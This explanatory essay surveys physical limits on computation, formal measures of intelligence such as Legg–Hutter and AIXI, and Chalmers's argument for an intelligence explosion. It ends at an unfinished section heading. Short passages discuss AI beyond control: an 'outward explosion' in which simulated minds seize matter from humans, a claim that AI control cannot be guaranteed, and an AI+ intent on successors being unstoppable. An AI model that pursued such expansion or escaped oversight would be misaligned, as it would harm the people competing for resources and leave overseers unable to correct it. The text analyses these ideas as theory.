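Erasing a bit of information means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one, so the difference between the bit's earlier states must be preserved elsewhere, normally in the random motion of molecules, as heat. Landauer's limit, the least energy this can take, is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that limit.

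Nobody knows exactly how much the brain computes. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and estimated it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. His preferred method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second.

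Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%. Other methods give widely varying results. Scaling up from artificial networks that predict the behaviour of the retina, for example, suggests 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain.

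These are estimates of what would be enough, which could be far more than the minimum. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith's summary of his findings, compares the problem to learning from an old steel bridge how many bricks a new bridge would need. One can work out a number of bricks that would be enough, but it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals".

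Landauer's figure, in bit erasures per second, is seven million times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Because the units differ, the ratio doesn't show that physics allows seven million brains' worth of thought for 20 watts. A FLOP consists of many simpler logic operations, and on ordinary chips many of these lose information. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If a FLOP erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would allow at most 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second, which is seven thousand times Carlsmith's figure.

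An operation need not erase any information. A NOT gate, for example, turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only such reversible steps. Landauer's limit therefore does not set a fixed maximum for the number of operations. In practice, even a reversible computer has to erase bits to correct its errors.

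Carlsmith also uses Landauer's limit to estimate an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP needed to imitate it, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs a second must be enough. He finds this bound plausible but does not consider the argument conclusive.

A gigawatt would power 50 million human brains, so a gigawatt data centre as efficient as the brain could run 50 million human-level minds without approaching any unfamiliar limit of physics.

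### A kilogram of computer

Energy limits how fast a computer can run as well as how much it can erase. Hans Bremermann derived a maximum of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter, though critics said he had misread the quantum relation between energy and time. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used a later theorem to do a similar calculation in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Under this theorem, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state distinguishable from the last, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

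Jacob Bekenstein showed that memory is limited too, because a region of a given size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, his bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimated a much lower limit of 2 × 10³¹ bits for the laptop, based on the number of states its energy could take up in that space.

Nobody could use such a laptop. To reach these figures, it would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require a power throughput of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the total output of the Sun.

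His figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and the bits changed as fast as normal electromagnetic forces allow, the computer could do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. That is 10²⁵ times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Even if each FLOP took a million of Lloyd's operations, the computer would still exceed Carlsmith's figure by a factor of 10¹⁹. However, if every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, roughly a million times as much power as humanity uses, so its computation would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Moving data in and out would also be hard. Lloyd calculates that a computer with only 10²³ bits would take about 10,000 years to read and write its whole memory once at 10¹² bits a second.

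### Planet-sized minds

A bigger computer can store and process more, but its parts are further apart. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures the resulting delay by counting how many processing cycles pass while a signal crosses the system. In a brain the number is about one, because neurons take roughly a millisecond per cycle and a signal at 100 metres a second covers ten centimetres in that time.

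A fast nerve signal crosses a whole brain in about 1.5 milliseconds, and light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine that signalled with light could therefore be 450 kilometres wide and still be as closely coordinated as a brain while thinking at human speed. If it thought a million times faster, it could be no more than 45 centimetres wide. Light takes about half a second to cross Jupiter, so a mind of that size would have to think some 300 times more slowly than we do to stay as closely coordinated.

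Sandberg also uses a looser standard, based on the hundreds of milliseconds that the human mind as a whole takes to act. By this standard, a human-like mind at normal speed could extend up to 30,000 kilometres before delays started to slow it down, and one a million times faster could be 30 metres across. Which standard applies depends on how often the distant parts of a mind need to exchange information.

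Heat imposes a second limit, because a sphere's volume grows faster than the surface through which it cools. A later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, calculates that a sphere producing as much heat per litre as a brain would melt if its radius exceeded 2 kilometres, even if it were made of a material that stayed solid up to 3,600 kelvin. Pumping coolant through it would help, but the pipes would take up space and push the processors further apart.

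The sphere can do more computing in total if it runs more slowly. For one type of reversible circuit, the post finds that cutting the speed to 3% reduces the heat by a factor of a thousand, so the sphere can be a thousand times wider and do about thirty million times as much computing. But the largest part that can stay in step grows only about thirty times wider, so the system as a whole becomes less unified.

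Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer, which he calls Zeus, combines all of these constraints. It is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the largest that would not collapse under its own weight. The processors form a layer 1,350 metres deep at the surface, and the connections between them fill nearly all of the interior. Zeus does up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second. It runs at 4 kelvin, where erasing a bit takes little energy, but it can shed only enough heat for 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. At top speed, fewer than one operation in 10¹⁶ could erase a bit. A processor would run through about 40 billion cycles before a signal arrived from the far side.

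Sandberg doubts that such delays necessarily prevent a large mind from being unified. The brain has fast low-level systems that handle most perception and movement, and slower ones that step in to regulate them. Our conscious mind seems unified to us even though it lags several hundred milliseconds behind some of what it thinks it is doing. A planet-sized mind might have many more such levels, with the highest working very slowly.

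This is possible, but the brain is weak evidence for it because the delays between its parts are far shorter than 40 billion cycles. A system whose parts had lived through centuries of their own time between messages might be closer to a civilisation than to a person. Bostrom would count it as a collective superintelligence if it performed well enough. A system would have to be small to think both very fast and as a single mind.

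### From computing power to intelligence

Hardware alone does not produce a mind. Carlsmith notes that in 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. That is 400 times his central estimate for the brain, yet nobody had a program that would make Fugaku as capable as a person. Carlsmith attributes much of the difficulty to creating the software, though memory and the speed of moving data could also have been obstacles. Chalmers had also argued, in 2010, that the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. Today's systems get their software by training, which takes far more computing than running the result.

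Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy. If they are right, making a machine more intelligent takes more than hardware that lets it examine more possibilities. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by 35. A computer 10²⁵ times as fast, which is the gap between Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter, could search only 16 moves further, eight for each player. Chess programs became strong by learning which possibilities to ignore.

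Running more copies of a system doesn't make any one of them more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might achieve much more than its members could alone. Partly for this reason, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau near the human level, at least if collectives count. They leave open how quickly the returns on extra computing will diminish. Logic and complexity also set limits. Sandberg left software limits out of his calculations but acknowledged that they might be harder to overcome than the physical ones.

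## Measuring intelligence without a human yardstick, since 2000

To find out how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be, we need a measure that doesn't depend on what humans can do. Operations per second measure hardware, and a test made for people stops being informative once a machine gets every question right. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) provided the starting point by defining an ideal agent, AIXI. In 2007 he and Legg used the same idea to define a measure of intelligence.

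### A score over all computable tasks

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so almost any game, test or job fits the scheme. In their Two Coins Game, for example, the player wins a dollar by guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess.

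To see how AIXI learns, suppose it has two buttons, and consider just three of its hypotheses: the left button always gives a reward (weight 1/2), the right button always does (1/4), and neither ever does (1/8). AIXI presses the left button, which has the higher expected reward. Nothing happens, which rules out the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis still has twice the weight of the third, so AIXI now gives the right button a two-thirds chance of producing a reward and presses it. The full version also plans ahead, and will accept a low reward now to get information that should lead to more reward later.

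The Legg–Hutter measure scores any agent on all the environments that AIXI considers possible:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- μ is an environment, including whatever it rewards.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
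- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.

Legg and Hutter had to decide how much early rewards should count relative to later ones. One agent might quickly settle for a strategy that earns 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 a round and then earns 1.0 a round. The first agent has the higher total until round 640, when the second catches up and then overtakes it. Legg and Hutter let the rewards in each environment determine the weighting, and they include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so an agent's expected total reward, V, never exceeds 1.

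A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works:

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.3125 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.625 |

With the first set of weights, A wins even though B does better in two of the three environments, because A does better in the simplest one. With the weights reversed, B wins easily.

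### The choice of reference machine

Both agents stayed the same when the weights changed. The weights depend on which universal machine one uses to measure complexity, because an environment that takes one bit to describe on one machine might take three on another.

This difference has a limit. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length to K. But with a 100-bit interpreter, the weight of a single environment can still change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

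The choice of machine hardly matters for pure prediction in the long run. A predictor sees each symbol whether or not it guessed right, so a poor choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent has no such protection, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. For any computable routine, however stupid, they construct a machine on which AIXI starts out nearly certain that departing from the routine leads to "hell", where the reward is zero for ever. AIXI then keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from it, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief.

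The same construction undermines the measure. A suitable choice of machine can make an AIXI designed for a different machine score close to the minimum, or make any given computable agent score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

These machines are arguably contrived. For example, one that makes AIXI indifferent between all its actions for a lifetime of m steps has no programs of m bits or fewer, and nobody would choose it for any other purpose. However, nobody has found a rule that picks out the natural machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease AIXI's trouble with bad starting beliefs. Even with that exploration, the score would still depend on the machine.

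A ranking that holds under any weighting would avoid the problem. An agent C that scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 would rank above both A and B whatever the weights. One mind *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. But Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards exactly what the first does and gives the second nothing.

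Dominance is therefore useful only over a narrower set of tasks, such as those people care about. The usual definition of superintelligence refers to such a set as "domains of interest". Humans then choose the tasks, but human performance doesn't set the maximum score.

### No free lunch, and no way to compute the score

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight. Suppose a program has to predict a string of ten binary digits, and all 1,024 strings are equally likely. Even after nine 1s in a row, the tenth digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so every program averages five correct guesses. These theorems seem to leave no room for general intelligence, let alone superintelligence.

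But the theorems require equal weights, and Υ gives simpler environments more weight. With those weights some agents do better than others, and AIXI does best. The weights also couldn't be equal over all computable environments, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite. If the objection ruled out minds more intelligent than ours, it would equally rule out our being more intelligent than worms.

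This reply doesn't show that simplicity is the right thing to favour. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal but welcomes their focus on decisions across many environments. The success of science is some evidence that our world has simple regularities, but it doesn't show which reference machine measures simplicity correctly.

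Another objection is that nobody can compute the score. To find K(μ), one would have to check what every shorter program does, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. AIXI cannot be built for the same reason.

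Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) described a computable substitute that is superior to any other agent limited to time t and size l. Its running time grows as t × 2^l. If l is only 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, 2^l is 2 × 10⁹⁰. Even Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would take about 10²² times the age of the universe to perform that many operations.

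A standard can be useful even if nobody can meet it. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't by itself explain how to build a modern engine. They suggest that training a large model to predict internet text approximates how AIXI predicts, and that adding planning would bring the model closer to AIXI. They consider this argument incomplete.

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it can't represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the AIXI framework to agents that are part of the world they reason about.

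### An explosion seen from inside and outside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used the theory to ask what would explode in an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds, the "insiders", living in a simulated world that runs on ever faster computers while ordinary humans, the "outsiders", watch.

If the extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their world equally, they have the same thoughts in the same order and notice only that the world outside slows down. If the speed grew quickly enough, they could live through an endless future in a finite stretch of our time without becoming any cleverer. If the extra power goes into creating more minds, each one stays as it was. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, but Hutter sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

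Speeding up only the minds should help them, because they can think longer about each observation. But they also get less new information per hour of thought, and Hutter suspects that thinking can extract only so much from limited data.

The outsiders soon can't follow what is happening. They can replay recordings of the insiders in slow motion, but they keep falling further behind. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its data, and perfectly compressed data look like random noise. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable to both outsiders and insiders.

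This conclusion depends on the insiders keeping to themselves. A compressed file looks like noise only to someone without the program that unpacks it. If the insiders sent out vaccines or mathematical proofs, outsiders would see some of their abilities. The insiders might also want more hardware. In what Hutter calls an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers, and the outsiders have to compete with them for it or flee.

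Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that no mind can improve on. Chess has one too, but it isn't feasible to find it by searching every possible game to the end, so players can only get closer to it. The measure Υ similarly has a maximum, AIXI's score, which machines can approach but never reach.

A maximum score does not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. The quantity 1/(1 − I) ranks programs in the same order but grows without limit as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess, where a small step towards perfection is only a small gain. But he allows that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny difference in Υ might determine which survives or holds power.

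Nobody knows how close humans are to the maximum. Hutter can't rule out that we are already nearly optimal at achieving our goals, but he doubts it. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good reason why we should be near the top. This extrapolation from animals is sensible, but the mathematics adds nothing to it, because a maximum would exist whether humans scored 1% of it or 99%.

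### What even the best agent cannot do

AIXI gets the highest average reward over all environments, but not necessarily the highest possible reward in each. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, it would guess correctly no more than half the time, and a child who always says "one" would do just as well.

Missing information often limits intelligent agents in this way. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that favoured the other side, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents. For example, if the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only twenty days, however clever the forecaster. An agent also learns only from what it does, so a doctor who gives a patient one drug never sees what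 another drug would have done for that patient at that moment.

Logic also sets limits, since no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, thinks it almost certain that no machine can break the laws of physics or compute what no Turing machine can compute. He considers these two limits equivalent because, as far as we know, a Turing machine can simulate any physical process.

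Alfonseca and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the same branch of logic in 2021. They argued that no general procedure can guarantee control of intelligent systems, because it could also be used to determine which programs eventually stop, and no general procedure can do that. Fox replies that the theorem usually applied to such questions doesn't cover every trait of a machine, so it may be possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent or contained. Even if no test works for every machine, it may still be possible to prove something about a particular one.

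Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. There are about 10⁸² orders in which to visit sixty towns, more than any computer could check one by one. Yet programs find the shortest route through thousands of towns by ruling out most orders without checking them individually. Genewein and colleagues note that limits from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods can do much better in practice.

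Humans face all these limits as well, so they do not reveal how much room there is between us and the best possible agent.

### Skill gained per unit of experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a designer can give a system almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard in a new game, one after a hundred matches and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent.

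Like Chollet's definition, Legg and Hutter's favours fast learners, because a slow learner collects less reward. But their score, Υ, does not penalise an agent for what its designer built in. A program built with ready-made answers for the million simplest environments would do very well on Υ, while Chollet's definition would discount most of its success.

A machine could outperform every human expert after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It would then be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which is about performance, but by Chollet's it might still be less intelligent than a child who picks up a new game in ten minutes.

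Chollet deliberately keeps the human yardstick. He thinks any measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and that the natural comparison for general AI is with humans, with both starting from similar basic knowledge. His ARC benchmarks are abstract puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that these benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, praises Chollet's definition but questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence.

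### Zenil's compression test

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to ARC because it compares machines with people. He and his colleagues designed a rival test, SuperARC, based on compression. According to King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), a system that can compress data into a short program has found a pattern in them, and can run the program to predict what comes next.

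A program that only prints the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 doesn't predict what comes next. A program that prints the square of each whole number, starting from 1, gives the same five numbers, then 36 and all the later terms. For a thousand squares, this program is also far shorter than the list.

The team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen and other language models on tasks that included finding the rule behind some data and predicting or generating short sequences. According to King's College London, the models mostly failed to get beyond "print" solutions, and some newer versions did worse than older ones. The team took this as a sign that developers were optimising their models for human-centred tests.

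*Nature Communications* later published the study. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil defines superintelligence as flawlessly abstracting the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted. This standard is much higher than exceeding the best humans, and closer to AIXI, so a system could fail to meet it and still be far more intelligent than we are.

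Short sequences are also poorly suited to testing compression. The program that computes a rule can be as long as a list of five numbers, and then printing the list is not clearly a worse answer. The choice of programming language also matters most for short sequences, for the same reason that Υ depends on a reference machine. A newer model could also score lower for reasons other than its developers' priorities, such as a change in how it responds to instructions.

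The results announced in April 2025 came from models that developers have since replaced. Nautilus reports that by June 2026 an amateur had used ChatGPT to solve a sixty-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős, and that ChatGPT provided the main idea. Zenil attributes such successes partly to the symbolic tools that developers now connect to language models, a combination he had long recommended. He also says that the researchers who expected pattern matching and more data to be enough were more right than he had believed.

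### Why a ranking fixes no distances

Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on which of any two minds is more intelligent, this would not tell us *how much* more intelligent it is, because many different sets of numbers fit the same ranking.

In chess, a gap of 400 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, means odds of ten to one in favour of the stronger player, and a gap of 800 points means a hundred to one. Elo is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds. A program that gains 100 points every year improves at a constant rate in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by about 78% a year. Both descriptions are correct, so there may be no single answer to whether chess programs have improved steadily or exponentially.

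Reliability behaves in the same way. When a system's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, it goes from failing once in a hundred tasks to once in a thousand. The success rate has risen by less than one percentage point, but the average number of tasks per failure has grown tenfold. At 100% that number becomes infinite, although nothing remarkable has happened to the system. The average number of tasks per failure is 1/(1 − I), where I is the success rate. Hutter used the same formula for chess.

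Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a human. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task that METR uses. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve much harder problems.

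The choice of scale also affects Chalmers's mouse comparison, under which a machine is superintelligent if it is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. If the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 100, the machine needs 199 when distance means the difference between scores, but 10,000 when it means the ratio. A machine that scored 500 would therefore be superintelligent only if distance means the difference.

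## The argument that human-level machines would lead to far greater minds, since 2010

Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than its designers could design one cleverer still, but he didn't show that every later machine could do the same. In 2010 Chalmers divided the argument into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Every line carries the condition "absent defeaters", which sets aside obstacles such as a nuclear war or a ban on research:

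1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long.

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" to mean intelligence greater than any human's, and "AI++" to mean intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

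Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway. IQ scores go up by about three points a decade, and culture and the economy develop too. In a 2012 reply to commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that at that rate IQ would rise by only 90 points in three centuries. That might bring people to AI+, but not to AI++, and he saw little reason to expect culture to close the gap in that time.

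### From people to AI+

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that people will be able to emulate a brain. He also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do it much faster because they can plan.

Shulman and Bostrom replied that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion, everyone able to consider the question will live on a planet where evolution succeeded. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to produce. Octopuses are better evidence, since they evolved their intelligence separately from us. Chalmers broadly accepted these points and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

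The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since people can't get more intelligent children by getting better at it. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible. Machine learning probably is, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. If the first AI were an emulated brain, it could still help researchers find an extendible method.

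Someone who rejects this premise has to hold that no mind can be more intelligent than ours, that no easy path leads from minds like ours to better ones, or that our ability to build minds stops exactly at our own level. Chalmers finds none of these very plausible. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) objected that nobody can extend a method without limit. But the second premise only requires extending a method slightly, just past the most intelligent human, and the third doesn't rely on extending any one method, because more intelligent systems could find new ones.

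Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, lists six objections to runaway growth in machine intelligence. One is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, for example, but people still had to invent every improvement to the learning algorithms.

However, in the second premise, people make the improvements. Walsh also says that the recent gains came largely from bigger networks and more data, which is what Chalmers means by extending a method. The objection is stronger against the third premise, which requires machines to do the designing. Walsh's example dates from 2016, when machines could contribute little to AI research.

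### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues from AI+ to AI++ by imagining a chain of systems in which each creates the next. If every system can create a successor that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own creator, the chain will eventually pass any given level of intelligence.

Chalmers's argument that each system could design a more intelligent one depends on a *proportionality thesis*: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent. If AI++ requires a hundred times human intelligence, on some scale that matches our intuitions, gains of 10% per generation would produce it in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system over about that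 many generations.

The result is very different if returns diminish. Chalmers considers a case where a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. A machine 21% more intelligent than the cleverest human would be AI+ but far short of AI++.

McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers pointed out that he defined each step in his chain as at least a fixed amount, δ, so the steps can't shrink below that size. This answers the formal objection, but it leaves open whether each system could create the next one.

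Chalmers's main evidence is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person designs nothing of comparable importance. This suggests that a slightly better designer can have much more impact, but the thesis requires such a designer to produce a still better one, and Turing's computer was not more intelligent than Turing.

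Walsh thinks the history of AI suggests diminishing returns, since early progress on a problem is often easy and later progress hard. He also cites the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that scientists need ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complex theories as they go deeper into a natural system such as the brain. Even if machines improved exponentially, the problems they had to solve could get harder even faster.

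Improvement could also get stuck at a design that every small change makes worse. Chalmers thinks this less likely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, so there are many paths to try. Designers can also notice a promising design quite unlike the current one and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping".

When Chalmers presented the argument at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience applied the same reasoning to teaching. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, would also be better at teaching teachers and could produce even better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, because their brains' capacity limits them. Machines can get larger or different "brains", so the comparison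 doesn't refute Chalmers, but it shows that being better at making something is not enough to cause an explosion.

Chalmers said in 2012 that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible minds. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on them.

As a fallback, he argued that speed and numbers might produce something close to AI++ even if nobody could find much better algorithms. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. If we were not like mice to such a being, he thought, we would at least be like dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so this would take hundreds of minds running about 158 million times faster than ours. But in 2010 Chalmers had stipulated that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence,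 so the fallback leads to a mind that produces vastly more but doesn't necessarily think better.

### Design ability and other abilities

Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that needs no general measure of intelligence, only two capacities, G and H. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. H is a capacity we care about for its own sake, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, then both capacities will explode unless something prevents it.

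The link between G and H can be weak. Suppose that a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G. If G grows by 10% per generation, this takes 73 generations instead of 49.

The link can also be indirect. A brilliant designer of minds might be good at creating happy minds even if it were not happy itself. A system that was excellent at programming but poor at diplomacy might be able to build a skilled diplomat. Chalmers admits that nobody knows how closely such abilities would go together in machines.

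At a seminar on the paper, Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks" that wouldn't lead to an intelligence explosion. Richard Brown reports this in the blog post *The Singularity, Again* and thinks Chalmers has an adequate response. On the version with G and H, one self-amplifying trick would be enough to start an explosion. But if the other tricks didn't depend on it, the result would be a machine far better than us at one thing, like today's chess programs, and not a superintelligence.

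### What could stop the explosion

Chalmers sorts the ways in which the explosion might fail to happen into structural obstacles, correlation obstacles and two kinds of defeater.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural obstacle | No relevant capacity amplifies itself | Humans are near the maximum; humans can't build anything better than themselves; returns diminish |
| Correlation obstacle | A capacity explodes without the abilities people care about | Programming improves enormously, but science and strategy don't |
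| Situational defeater | Circumstances stop people or machines from using their capacity | A nuclear war, an accident, a shortage of energy or money |
| Motivational defeater | People or machines don't want to use it, or someone prevents them | A ban on research; an AI+ that sees no benefit in creating its successor |

He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely, though far from certain. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy told him that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A wish to slow down is not yet a defeater, since it may only delay the outcome. If the first AI+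 strongly wanted to create greater successors, it might be impossible to stop.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci attacked the argument in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies after hearing Chalmers speak in New York. He complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, extrapolated from trends in computing power, left it to others to prove him wrong, and replaced intelligence with an unspecified quantity "G". He also thought the phrase "absent defeaters" made the argument empty, because it amounted to saying that a claim is true unless something proves it false.

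Chalmers answers several of these complaints in the published paper. He defines all three terms and says that hardware trends are a poor guide because the bottleneck is software. Brown, who had also heard the talk, says that the argument doesn't depend on extrapolation. Chalmers limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from *using* a capacity to create other intelligent systems. If humans have no such capacity, or if returns diminish, one of the premises is false and he can't explain the failure away as a defeater. Pigliucci's complaint about G is harder to dismiss, because Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate but has no measurements that show it amplifying itself.

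### Room above the human level

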